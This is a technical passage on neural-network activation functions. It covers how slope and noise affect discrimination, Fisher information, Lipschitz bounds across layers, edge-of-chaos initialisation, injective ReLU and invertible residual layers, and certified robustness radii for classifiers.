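A gain of g thus has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by g² and the starting weights by g. Raising K from 0.1 to 0.3 multiplies the effective learning rate by nine. Training is slow when the learning rate is too low and unstable when it is too high, so we should expect an intermediate K to work best whether or not steeper neurons discriminate better.

### Noise before and after the activation function

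So far, all the noise has entered after the activation function. If the pre-activation is noisy, a steep function amplifies that noise along with the signal.

Let the pre-activation carry Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν_in, and let independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν_out enter afterwards. Near a pre-activation z where the slope is s > 0, and for noise small enough that the graph is nearly straight, the function multiplies the input noise by s. Variances of independent noises add, so the output has a total variance of s²ν_in² + ν_out². Two pre-activations a small distance δ apart give average outputs sδ apart, so

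D = sδ / √(s²ν_in² + ν_out²) = δ / √(ν_in² + ν_out²/s²)

The slope appears only beside ν_out, so a steeper slope reduces the effect of the output noise but not that of the input noise. If ν_in is zero, D is proportional to the slope, as in the original claim. If ν_out is zero, the slope cancels and D = δ/ν_in for every s above zero.

With δ = 0.02 and noise of 0.01 in both the input and the output, the sigmoid at its steepest point gives D ≈ 0.49 and an error rate of about 40%. A gain of 10 raises D to about 1.86 and lowers the error rate to 18%. No further gain can bring D above 2 or the error rate below about 16%, because the input noise alone causes that many errors.

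In *The Effect of Catecholamines on Performance*, Servan-Schreiber, Printz and Cohen find that a single unit detecting a signal in noisy input has the same best achievable performance for any strictly increasing activation function σ. The unit reports a signal whenever its output exceeds a threshold t, which happens exactly when its input exceeds σ⁻¹(t). Changing the gain therefore moves the best threshold but leaves the same hits and false alarms available. The result doesn't require Gaussian noise or a linear activation function.

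The result changes when a second unit follows and more noise enters between the two. Raising the first unit's gain then increases the distance between its two average outputs but not the later noise, so the second unit can detect the signal more reliably. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues tested this in a small network trained to detect when a letter appeared twice in a row in a sequence. They added noise to the units of its intermediate and output layers. Raising the gain of these units from 1.0 to 1.1 cut the share of missed repetitions from 13.0% to 6.6%, while the false alarm rate barely changed, from 0.75% to 0.78%. Raising the gain of the final response unit alone made no difference, as the single-unit result predicts.

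In *How Do Efficient Coding Strategies Depend on Origins of Noise* (2016), Brinkman, Weber and colleagues asked which slope is best when the output range is fixed. In their model of a sensory pathway, a normally distributed stimulus passes through a nonlinear function, and noise can enter before, during or after this step. They searched for the function that lets a linear readout recover the stimulus with the smallest mean squared error, and compared the cases at equal signal-to-noise ratios. The best function became shallower as the noise before it grew, and steeper as the noise after it grew, until its output showed little more than whether the stimulus was above or below average.

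The slope is shallower because the function's range is limited. Input noise spreads the pre-activations over a wider interval, and a steep function would push many of them into saturation. Extra steepness can therefore worsen discrimination over the whole distribution of inputs, even though it does no harm according to the formula for D when the noise is in the input. That formula covers only small differences near one point.

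### Fisher information

Neuroscientists study the same question with a tuning curve, which gives a neuron's average firing rate for each value of a stimulus, such as the angle of an edge or the loudness of a sound. The curve corresponds to the activation function, and the noise is the variation in firing between presentations of the same stimulus. The same mathematics applies to artificial neurons, but the numerical results do not, because artificial neurons usually compute with far less noise.

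The standard local measure is Fisher information, written J. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, give it as the squared slope of the tuning curve when the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. For constant Gaussian noise of any size, it is

J = σ′(z)² / ν_out²

For two inputs a small distance δ apart, D is δ times the square root of J. Kriegeskorte and Wei also give a lower bound, a constant divided by √J, on the smallest difference that an observer can reliably detect. Under constant output noise, the largest possible value of J is L²/ν_out², so the Lipschitz constant L determines how well the neuron can tell nearby inputs apart where it is most sensitive.

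Even for fine discrimination, the steepest point is not always the best one. The firing of real neurons is often close to a Poisson process, in which the variance of the spike count equals its mean. Fisher information is then the squared slope divided by the firing rate. Suppose the rate is r times the sigmoid's output p. The slope of the rate is rp(1 − p), so

J = r²p²(1 − p)² / (rp) = rp(1 − p)²

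This is largest at p = 1/3 (z ≈ −0.69), where it is about 19% higher than at the steepest point. The slope is a little smaller there, but the noise drops by more than the slope does.

A bounded increasing function can rise only so far, so the best place for its steep part depends on which inputs occur. McDonnell and Stocks (2008), in *Maximally Informative Stimuli and Tuning Curves for Sigmoidal Rate-Coding Neurons and Populations*, derived the increasing curve that maximises mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the input from reading the output. When the noise is small and constant, the curve's height at each input equals the share of inputs below that value, so its slope is proportional to how common inputs are there. A sigmoid with a gain of 10 suits inputs clustered tightly around zero but is a poor choice for inputs spread evenly between −5 and 5.

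That derivation requires weak noise. *Neural Population Coding is Optimized by Discrete Tuning Curves* (2008) finds that the most informative curve for a Poisson neuron with limited time to fire is a staircase. This curve has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps, and the neuron can't distinguish inputs on the same step. But ignoring small input differences can leave the remaining outputs far enough apart to distinguish despite the noise.

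### The best-encoded stimulus shifts with the noise

Fisher information measures how well a neuron can distinguish neighbouring inputs. In *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, Butts and Goldman (2006) studied a broader task, identifying one stimulus among many. They began with a bell-shaped tuning curve. Under constant noise, its Fisher information is highest on the flanks, where the curve is steep, and zero at the peak, where it is flat.

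Butts and Goldman use a measure called the stimulus-specific information. It first scores each possible response by how much that response reduces uncertainty about the stimulus. A stimulus's score is then the average over the responses it produces, and the best-encoded stimulus is the one with the highest score. Butts and Goldman computed these scores numerically with all stimuli equally likely, first for a model neuron and then for neurons whose tuning curves and noise came from published recordings.

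For the model neuron, whose curve peaked at 0° and had a width (standard deviation) of 30°, the best-encoded stimuli at low noise were at ±37°, close to the steepest points. With four times the noise, the best-encoded stimulus was at the peak, where the slope is zero. The recorded neurons behaved in a similar way:

- A wind-detecting neuron of the cricket encoded directions of ±67° best at its measured noise level, and the direction at its peak when Butts and Goldman tripled the noise.
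- A neuron in the primary visual cortex with an average firing rate encoded its peak best. With three times that firing rate, which means less noise relative to the signal, the best-encoded stimuli were near the steep flanks.

Strong noise makes the responses to neighbouring stimuli overlap, so the steep flanks lose their advantage. Noise rarely raises a background response to a very high firing rate, so such a rate still reliably indicates that the stimulus is near the peak, though not exactly where.

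When only two stimuli were possible, noise no longer shifted the optimum. For a pair 6° apart, the steep flanks were best at every noise level, even at four times the level that had moved the optimum to the peak. For a pair in opposite directions, the peak was best at every noise level. Slope is therefore the right guide to fine discrimination, even in heavy noise, but a poor one when the task also involves telling widely separated inputs apart.

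### The same question for sigmoidal curves

Unlike a bell-shaped curve, most activation functions level off instead of coming back down. In *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, Yarrow and Seriès (2015) repeated the analysis for sigmoidal tuning curves. Their simulated neuron fired about 5 times per second for the weakest stimuli and 45 times for the strongest, with Poisson noise and 401 equally likely stimuli. They counted spikes over periods ranging from 5 milliseconds to 1 second, with longer periods averaging out more of the noise.

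When spikes were counted over the shortest times, the information about a stimulus was almost proportional to the firing rate, so the neuron encoded stimuli on the upper plateau best. Most counts were zero for every stimulus, and a single spike made a stimulus on the plateau more likely. With somewhat longer counting times, the neuron encoded stimuli in both flat regions better than those on the steep part between them. A low count then indicated the lower region and a high count the upper, while a middling count could have come from almost any stimulus. The steep part became the best-encoded region only with still longer counting times, in agreement with Fisher information.

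Adding neurons had much the same effect as counting for longer. Yarrow and Seriès measured how much information one neuron adds to a population's total, and found that this information closely matched the pattern of Fisher information with about 100 neurons and counting times of about 100 milliseconds. Slope is therefore more informative about a neuron in a large population than about a lone neuron in heavy noise.

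They also asked how close together stimuli must be for slope to be the right guide. In simulations with 81 neurons, discrimination changed from fine to coarse when the spacing was roughly the width of the curve's steep part, which they define as its total rise divided by its maximum slope. That width is R/L, the distance at which the Lipschitz ceiling and the range ceiling on D meet. It is 4 for sigmoid(z) and 0.4 for sigmoid(10z), so separating two inputs 1 apart is fine discrimination for the first function and coarse discrimination for the second. For inputs at −0.5 and 0.5, the outputs differ by 0.245 after sigmoid(z) and by 0.987 after sigmoid(10z). Raising the gain from 10 to 100 would add only another 0.013.

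## How differences between inputs grow or shrink across layers

In a deep network, the difference between two inputs passes through many layers before it reaches a given neuron, and each layer can stretch or shrink it. Let one layer compute σ(Wx + b), where the activation function σ has Lipschitz constant L and the weight matrix W has spectral norm ‖W‖. For any two inputs x and y,

‖σ(Wx + b) − σ(Wy + b)‖ ≤ L·‖W(x − y)‖ ≤ L·‖W‖·‖x − y‖

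The bias cancels in the subtraction, W stretches any vector by at most a factor of ‖W‖, and the activation function enlarges each entry of W(x − y) by at most a factor of L, so the layer enlarges differences by at most a factor of L‖W‖. For example, if W has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), differences grow by a factor of at most 6.71 in a ReLU layer and 6.71/4 ≈ 1.68 in a sigmoid layer.

Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the factors multiply. A network f with K layers therefore satisfies the product bound:

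Lipschitz constant of f ≤ L₁‖W₁‖ · L₂‖W₂‖ · … · L_K‖W_K‖

Luo and colleagues prove the multiplication step for every p-norm, as long as the same norm is used throughout. In *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Pintore and Després (2024) credit the bound to Szegedy and colleagues and call it very pessimistic for deep networks, since a single pair of inputs is seldom the worst case in every layer.

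Small differences between the Lipschitz constants of activation functions compound quickly with depth. For ten sigmoid layers whose weight matrices all have spectral norm 1, the product bound is (1/4)¹⁰, so the network shrinks every difference between inputs by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576. In a chain of ten single sigmoid neurons with weight 1 and bias 0, the inputs 0 and 1 give outputs only 0.00000034 apart.

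With ReLU, the product bound for the same ten weight matrices is 1, so differences cannot grow, but the bound does not determine how much they shrink. In a chain of ten ReLU neurons with weight 1 and bias 0, the inputs 1 and 2 stay 1 apart, while −1 and −2 both become 0 in the first layer. GELU's constant of 1.129 gives a bound of about 3.4 after ten layers, so unit-norm weights alone do not rule out growth.

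If every weight matrix has spectral norm 4 instead of 1, the upper bound on the sigmoid network's Lipschitz constant rises to 1. However, a difference between inputs can keep its size only if the pre-activations stay near zero in every layer.

### Skip connections

Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add their input back to the output of an inner function g and so compute x + g(x). If g has Lipschitz constant c, the triangle inequality gives

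‖x + g(x) − y − g(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ (1 + c)·‖x − y‖

Luo and colleagues extend this rule to any network that splits into branches and then adds them together. They multiply the constants along each path from input to output, then add up the products. A stack of ten residual blocks has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, because each block has one path through g and one around it. If every inner function has constant 1, the product along each path is 1 and the bound is 1,024, compared with 1 without the skip connections.

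A residual block x + g(x) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + c, where c is the constant of g. The block x + ReLU(x) reaches this limit of 2, since it doubles any difference between positive inputs. The block x − ReLU(x) has the same limit, but its slope is 1 for negative inputs and 0 for positive ones, so its true constant is 1. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) notes that the limit 1 + c is hard to improve without further assumptions about g, but that certain forms of g keep the block's constant at 1.

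### Typical growth in wide random networks

The product bound covers the worst pair of inputs. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) studied what happens to a typical pair in a network with random weights, which is how most networks start training. Suppose each layer has N neurons and every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance V/N, where V is called the weight variance. Dividing by N keeps the pre-activations about the same size at any width. The biases are also random, with their own variance.

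Let two nearby inputs produce pre-activations that differ by δ_j at neuron j of some layer. After the activation function, the difference is about σ′(z_j)·δ_j, so neuron i of the next layer receives the difference

Σ_j W_ij · σ′(z_j) · δ_j

Because the weights are independent with mean zero, the cross terms vanish from the expected square, which leaves

(V/N) · Σ_j σ′(z_j)² · δ_j²

In a wide layer, for a difference in a random direction, the average of the products is close to the product of the averages. Each layer therefore multiplies the mean squared difference by

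χ = V · E[σ′(z)²]

The second factor is the mean squared slope over normally distributed pre-activations z. The distance itself changes by a factor of √χ. If χ is below 1, nearby inputs converge from layer to layer, and Poole and colleagues call the network ordered. If χ is above 1, nearby inputs separate and the network is chaotic. The boundary χ = 1 is often called the "edge of chaos".

The Lipschitz constant L also limits this typical growth, because the mean squared slope cannot exceed L². For the sigmoid, the mean squared slope is at most 1/16, so nearby inputs can separate only if V exceeds 16. For tanh, V must exceed 1, and by more if the pre-activations often saturate the neurons.

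A chaotic network separates nearly identical inputs but loses information about how similar two inputs were. In tanh networks, the correlation between the two pre-activation vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) settles at a value below 1 that is the same for every starting pair. In an ordered network, it settles at 1. Poole and colleagues found that correlations typically take about 20 layers to approach their final value, while the lengths of the vectors take only about 4.

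Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, worked out how many layers this loss takes. In an ordered network, the gap between the correlation and 1 falls in proportion to e^(−l/ξ) after l layers, with

ξ = −1/ln χ

The depth scale ξ is about 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and 99.5 for χ = 0.99, and it becomes infinite at the boundary. χ also determines how the error signal used in gradient descent changes with depth, because that signal passes backwards through the same slopes and weights. The signal vanishes with depth in ordered networks and explodes in chaotic ones. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks on the small-image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that training worked only if the depth was not much greater than ξ.

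Noise such as dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, removes the sharp boundary because it makes even two copies of the same input diverge. Schoenholz and colleagues show that any amount of dropout keeps the depth scale ξ finite. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) derives the corresponding scale for noisy ReLU networks, and describes it as controlling how deep "discriminatory information about the inputs can propagate".

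### The critical weight variance of ReLU

Random pre-activations are positive half the time, so ReLU's mean squared slope is 1/2, whatever their size. Hence

χ = V/2, which equals 1 when V = 2

Setting V = 2 also keeps the lengths of the vectors constant across layers if the biases are zero. ReLU keeps half of the mean square of its pre-activations, so a mean square of q becomes Vq/2 plus the variance of the biases in the next layer. He initialisation, a widely used rule for drawing starting weights, sets V = 2 to keep this mean square constant. *Dropout Universality* (2026) treats the condition on differences as more fundamental.

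At V = 2, a small difference in a random direction keeps roughly its original length through ten layers, but the worst-case bound is far larger. A wide square matrix of such weights has a spectral norm close to 2√2, or about 2.83, so the product bound for ten layers is about 32,768.

The growth factor of 1 holds only for differences so small that both inputs are on the same side of the kink at nearly every neuron. Where one pre-activation is positive and the other negative, ReLU transmits only part of the difference. The share of such neurons grows with the angle between the two vectors, so large differences shrink even at V = 2. If ε is the gap between the correlation and 1, one layer changes it to approximately

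ε − (2√2/3π)·ε^(3/2)

*On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) proves that the gap approaches 9π²/(2l²) after l layers. At layer 100 this is about 0.0044, so the two vectors are about 9% of their length apart, almost regardless of how different the inputs were. On the boundary for a smooth function such as tanh, the gap falls only as 1/l, so those networks preserve differences to a greater depth.

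Raising V above 2 does not make inputs easier to tell apart. *Initializing ReLU networks in an expressive subspace of weights* (2021) finds that ReLU networks with independent weights have no chaotic phase, because any two inputs become correlated for every choice of the weight and bias variances. Above 2, the distances between vectors grow, but the vectors grow faster. Floating-point rounding errors are proportional to the size of the numbers, so a difference that shrinks relative to the vectors becomes harder to detect.

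### Networks of finite width

The formula for χ assumes infinitely wide layers. In a real network, the average over N neurons varies from layer to layer, and so does the growth factor. Suppose each layer multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. Averaged over many networks, the squared distance stays constant, but in a typical network it shrinks by about 1% every two layers, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The average doesn't shrink because in a few networks most of the factors are 1.1, and the squared distance grows large.

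Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calculated this effect by treating the logarithm of the distance between two inputs as a random walk. To keep a typical distance constant, the weight variance must be larger than the infinite-width theory predicts. For tanh networks of width N with a bias variance of 0.05, the correction is about 8/N. Simulations at N = 64 gave 0.14, slightly more than the formula's 0.12. For ReLU, the critical weight variance rises from 2 to 2e^(5/(2N)), or about 2.08 at N = 64. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether the boundary moves at all. Caesar attributes the disagreement to the fact that calculations averaged over many networks, whereas simulations followed single ones.

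The correction affects signals more than trained accuracy. On the infinite-width boundary, the squared distance between two nearby inputs typically shrinks by a factor of about 14 over a hundred tanh layers of width 64. Caesar also trained a hundred such networks with 96 layers on MNIST for each of several starting rules. Their mean accuracy was 71.3% with a standard rule that sets V = 1, 89.3% on the infinite-width boundary and 90.3% on the corrected one. The difference between the last two could be due to chance.

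### The worst case in a random ReLU network

Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, estimated the true Lipschitz constant of random ReLU networks. They considered networks with d inputs, one output and L hidden layers, with V = 2 in the hidden layers and a variance of 1 for each weight in the last. For wide networks without biases, the Euclidean constant is with high probability of the order

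√(d · ln(eL))

This means it lies between two fixed multiples of this expression. Going from 1 hidden layer to 100 multiplies the expression by only 2.4, but multiplies the product bound by more than 10⁴⁴.

The Lipschitz constant depends mostly on the direction in which the input changes. At a fixed input, a small change in a random direction typically moves the output by about the size of the change, while a change of the same size in the worst direction moves it about √d times as far. For a 28 × 28 image, √d is 28. Searching over all inputs for the most sensitive one multiplies this by only √(ln(eL)). In the maximum norm, where an attacker may change every pixel a little, the constant is of the order d·√(ln(eL)).

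The proof requires a width of at least the order dL⁶·ln(eL), which is far beyond practical networks if the depth L is large. For networks with random biases, Dirksen and colleagues prove the same lower bound, but their upper bound contains √L + √(ln N) in place of √(ln(eL)), so how fast the Lipschitz constant grows with depth in that case is unknown. All of these results describe networks before training, and training can change the constant considerably.

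### The constant as a measure of expressiveness

A network that can turn small input changes into large output changes might be able to represent more complicated functions. Zhou and Schoellig (2019), in *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures*, therefore proposed the Lipschitz constant as a measure of expressiveness. Other measures, such as the number of flat pieces in a ReLU network's graph, apply only to certain activation functions. The Lipschitz constant also applies to the function the network should learn, so the network and that function can be compared directly.

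Zhou and Schoellig derived upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant of networks with random weights. The upper bound is the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms. The lower bound is the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which is the Lipschitz constant of the same network without its activation functions. Both bounds grow exponentially with depth if the weights are large enough, and they conclude that expressiveness does too.

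A ReLU network's Lipschitz constant can be smaller than the norm of the product of its weight matrices. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has weights 1 and −1 in both layers, so the product of its matrices is 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2. But the network computes x, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. For tanh networks with zero biases, the norm of the product is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because at the input 0 every tanh has slope 1 and the network's derivative equals the product of its matrices.

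Estimates by Dirksen and colleagues show that, with He initialisation, the Lipschitz constant of a wide network without biases hardly grows with depth, even though the upper bound grows exponentially, by a factor of about 2.83 per layer.

A large Lipschitz constant shows that a network stretches some differences between inputs strongly, but not that it computes a complicated function, which also needs bends. The function 1,000x has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, but a single weight can represent it. Poole and colleagues note that a straight line can also be long, so they measured how sharply a network bends a curve of inputs as well as how much it lengthens the curve. In chaotic networks, the total bending grew exponentially with depth.

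In control problems, how much a network stretches differences between inputs can be all that matters. Zhou and Schoellig placed random networks in a feedback loop that remains stable if the network's Lipschitz constant is small enough. They arranged 300 neurons in one, three, six, 15 or 30 hidden layers and sampled 50 networks of each depth, with weights of variance 1. All the networks with one or three layers were stable, compared with 40% of those with six and 32% of those with 15 or 30.

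### When a layer merges inputs

An upper limit on growth allows a network to map two inputs to the same output. The lower Lipschitz constant of f, the largest m for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≥ m·‖x − y‖

holds for all x and y, rules this out if it is positive. For an increasing activation function, m is the smallest slope or the limit that the slopes approach from above. Leaky ReLU has m = α and ReLU has m = 0. Sigmoid, tanh, softplus and ELU never give two numbers the same output, but they also have m = 0, because their slopes tend to 0. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) lists softplus and ELU among the functions that preserve a lower bound, which is true only if something keeps the pre-activations from becoming very negative.

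Lower constants multiply across layers, as upper ones do. If W has at least as many rows as columns, its lower constant is its smallest singular value, and the layer's lower constant is at least that value times m, the activation's lower constant. Ten leaky ReLU layers with α = 0.01 and orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve all lengths, therefore have a lower constant of at least 10⁻²⁰. This bound guarantees that distinct inputs stay distinct in exact arithmetic, but not in floating-point arithmetic with 7 or 16 significant digits.

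A ReLU layer merges different inputs into the same output when too few of its neurons are active (have positive pre-activations). With two neurons that simply copy their two inputs, (−1, 2) and (−3, 2) both become (0, 2). Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020), in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, prove that a layer with n inputs and fewer than 2n neurons always merges some inputs. For a layer without biases, let x be an input at which no pre-activation is zero. Near x, only the active neurons carry information, so at least n of them are needed to determine the input's n numbers. The same is true near −x, where every pre-activation has the opposite sign. No neuron is active at both points, so the layer needs at least 2n neurons to keep all inputs distinct.

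A ReLU layer with n input dimensions can keep all inputs distinct with exactly 2n neurons. Let the first n have the weights B and the others −B, where B is an invertible matrix. Subtracting ReLU(−Bx) from ReLU(Bx) gives Bx, from which x can be recovered. Random weights generally require more neurons. As n grows, a layer with independent Gaussian weights almost certainly merges some inputs if it has at most 3.3n neurons, and almost certainly merges none if it has at least 10.5n. Most ReLU layers are narrower than that, so they usually merge some inputs, though not necessarily ones that occur in practice. For instance, a ReLU layer that copies its input sets negative values to zero, but it changes nothing when it follows another ReLU layer, because that layer's outputs are all non-negative.

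If a ReLU layer merges nothing, its lower constant is positive. Freeman and Haider (2025), in *Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval*, determined it to within a factor of two. For each input, keep only the rows of W that belong to active neurons, and find the smallest factor by which this reduced matrix can stretch a vector. If s is the lowest such factor over all inputs, then

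s/2 ≤ m ≤ s

The layer with outputs ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) has s = 1. It maps 1 to (1, 0) and −1 to (0, 1), which reduces their distance from 2 to √2. No other pair's distance shrinks by a larger factor, so the layer's lower constant is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The earlier bound by Puthawala and colleagues divided s by the square root of twice the number of neurons, which guaranteed only 0.022s for 1,000 neurons.

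### Invertible residual networks

Residual blocks offer a simpler way to keep inputs distinct. If the inner function g has a constant c below 1, it can cancel only part of the difference that the skip connection carries:

‖x + g(x) − y − g(y)‖ ≥ ‖x − y‖ − ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≥ (1 − c)·‖x − y‖

Together with the earlier rule, this keeps the block's stretching factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. The condition c < 1 matters because the block x − ReLU(x) has c = 1 and maps every positive input to 0.

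The block also has an inverse. To recover x from y = x + g(x), start with x₀ = y and repeat

x_(k+1) = y − g(x_k)

Each step multiplies the remaining error by at most c, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem the sequence converges to the only solution. With g(x) = 0.5·tanh(x) and y = 1, the sequence begins 1, 0.619, 0.725, 0.690, 0.701 and converges to about 0.698. Reducing the error a millionfold takes at most 20 steps when c = 0.5 and at most 132 when c = 0.9.

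*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) credits this method to Behrmann and colleagues (2019). Normalising flows, for example, use it to learn an invertible map between a complicated data distribution and a simple one. To find the probability of a data point, these models map the point to the simple distribution and correct for how much the map stretches volumes.

The condition on c depends directly on the activation function's constant. With ReLU, keeping the spectral norm of every weight matrix in g below 1 is enough. SiLU's constant is about 1.0998, so a designer must compensate for the excess over 1. *Transferability and interpretability of vibrational normalizing-flow coordinates* (2025) divides SiLU by 1.1 in a ten-block network that learns coordinates for molecular vibrations. *Semantic Latent Alignment for Flow Matching with Invertible Bi-Lipschitz Adapters*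 (2026) leaves SiLU unchanged and limits the norm of each hidden layer's weights to 1/1.1. The last layer then sets c to a chosen value below 1.

That design allows 50 steps for the inversion. Those steps are guaranteed to reduce the error a millionfold only if c is at most about 0.76, but the error often falls faster than the guarantee. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025), which uses such networks to reconstruct signals from measurements, reports that 10 to 20 steps are enough in most cases.

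A stack of blocks has much weaker limits than a single block. With c = 0.9, ten blocks can shrink a difference by a factor of 10¹⁰ or stretch it by a factor of 613. With c = 0.5, the factors are 1,024 and 58. A smaller c preserves distances better, but it keeps each block closer to copying its input, so the network needs more blocks to represent the same function.

### Uncertainty that grows with distance

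A model should be less certain about an input that is unlike anything in its training data. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) calls an uncertainty estimate distance-aware if it rises as the input moves away from the training data. An upper Lipschitz constant is enough for a crude estimate of this kind. Suppose that the true function and the network both have constant L, and that the network's error at the nearest training point is e. At a distance r from that point, each function can have moved by at most Lr, so the error is at most

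e + 2Lr

This bound uses the distance between raw inputs. Many methods use the distance between the outputs of a late layer, which better reflects what matters for the task. For example, SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) places a Gaussian process on top of a residual network whose weights are limited in size. A Gaussian process is a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples.

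Such a method needs both an upper and a lower constant. If the layers below merge an unfamiliar input with a familiar one, the Gaussian process receives the same numbers for both and assigns them the same confidence. If the layers stretch small differences too much, an ordinary input lands far from all the training examples and looks unfamiliar. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* uses the same two limits in another kind of model and adds a training penalty that pushes the network toward satisfying them.

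*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) searches an already trained network for an intermediate layer that preserves distances well enough, rather than limiting the weights during training. To find this layer, it uses neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's last layers to move all training images of one class to nearly the same point. Collapse helps classification but erases the distances that an uncertainty estimate needs, so the method attaches its distance-aware output to an earlier layer. It selects that layer by measurement, so it doesn't prove that every pair of distinct inputs stays distinct there.

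## From a Lipschitz bound to a certified radius

A classifier's prediction changes only when another class's score reaches the highest one. A Lipschitz bound limits how much the scores can change when the input moves a given distance. Together with the gap between the two highest scores at the original input, the bound gives a certified radius, a distance from that input within which the prediction cannot change.

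Let F map inputs to class scores, and let L be a Lipschitz bound for F in the Euclidean norm. Let c be the predicted class at an input x, and j any other class. Class j can only win where the difference

g(x) = F_c(x) − F_j(x)

is no longer positive. Adding a change δ to the input changes the score vector by some vector v, whose length is at most L‖δ‖, and changes g by v_c − v_j. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

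|v_c − v_j| ≤ √(1² + 1²)·‖v‖ ≤ √2·L·‖δ‖

The difference between two scores therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2·L. In the worst case, one score falls by as much as the other rises. If v has length 1, for example, each score changes by 0.71 and the gap between them shrinks by 1.41.

The margin M(x) is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. No class can overtake c while √2·L·‖δ‖ is smaller than M(x), so the certified radius is

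R(x) = M(x) / (√2·L)

With a margin of 1.2 and L = 2, the radius is 1.2/(1.414 × 2), or about 0.424. Once L is known, calculating the radius takes only one subtraction and one division on scores the classifier already computes.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this rule for the Euclidean norm in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Brau and colleagues give the version for other p-norms, which replaces √2 with 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. In the maximum norm the factor is 2, because one score can fall by L‖δ‖ while another rises by the same amount.

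### Neither the constant nor the margin is enough alone

Multiplying all the scores in the example by 10 raises the margin to 12 and L to 20, so the radius is still 0.424 and the predicted class is the same. Dividing the scores by 2 instead makes the network 1-Lipschitz, again with the same radius. L alone is not enough to judge a classifier's robustness, because rescaling the scores can give L any positive value without changing the predictions or the radius.

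Temperature scaling, a common example of such rescaling, divides the scores by a number T before the softmax so that the network's confidence better matches how often it is right. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that this division leaves every certified radius unchanged.

A large margin alone does not make a prediction robust. Brau and colleagues compared two classifiers around one photograph from CIFAR-10. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 in a well-chosen direction reduced it to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of 0.34. Its margin was 30 times smaller, but its prediction was guaranteed not to change over more than three times the distance. ResNet-56's margin fell at an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 146/√2,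 or about 103. This comparison uses a single image, so it does not show how large the difference usually is.

### Larger radii from the same network

The factor √2·L covers the worst pair of classes that any last layer could produce. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a rule that uses the actual last layer. Let w_c and w_j be the rows of its weight matrix for the two classes, and let L′ be a Lipschitz bound for all the layers before it. The difference between the two scores then has a constant of at most

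L′·‖w_c − w_j‖

Suppose two classes have rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The matrix has spectral norm 1.34, so the general rule gives √2 × 1.34·L′, or about 1.90·L′. The distance between the rows is 0.63, so the second rule gives 0.63·L′, a third of that value, which triples the certified radius. The general rule is loose here because moving in the direction the matrix stretches most raises both scores equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

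A local constant can enlarge the radius further. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, published the first guarantees of this kind for individual inputs. They take a ball of radius r around x and find a bound K_j on how fast the difference between classes c and j can change within it. The certified radius is the smallest value of

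(F_c(x) − F_j(x)) / K_j

over all other classes j, but never more than r, because the bound does not apply outside the ball. If the smallest ratio is 0.6 and r is 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5. A larger ball raises this cap but may also include steeper regions, so they choose the r that gives the best result.

One argument for local constants is that the scores of an ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat within each class and change sharply between classes. The global constant depends only on those sharp changes, even when it is applied to an input far from any of them.

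This calculation depends on the slope of the activation function. If a neuron has weight vector u and pre-activation z at x, its pre-activation stays between z − r‖u‖ and z + r‖u‖ inside the ball. For a softplus neuron with z = −3, ‖u‖ = 5 and r = 0.2, the pre-activation ranges from −4 to −2, and the slope from 0.018 to 0.119. The global constant allows slopes up to 1. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than global ones. The experiments covered only networks with one hidden layer, because the computation their method requires grows quickly with depth.

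### Training losses that enlarge margins

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For an input whose correct class is y, it equals

log(1 + Σ_(j≠y) e^(F_j − F_y))

The loss falls as the correct score rises relative to the others, so training already favors larger margins. But a network with no limit on L can also reduce the loss on correctly classified inputs by scaling up all its scores, which does not increase any certified radius.

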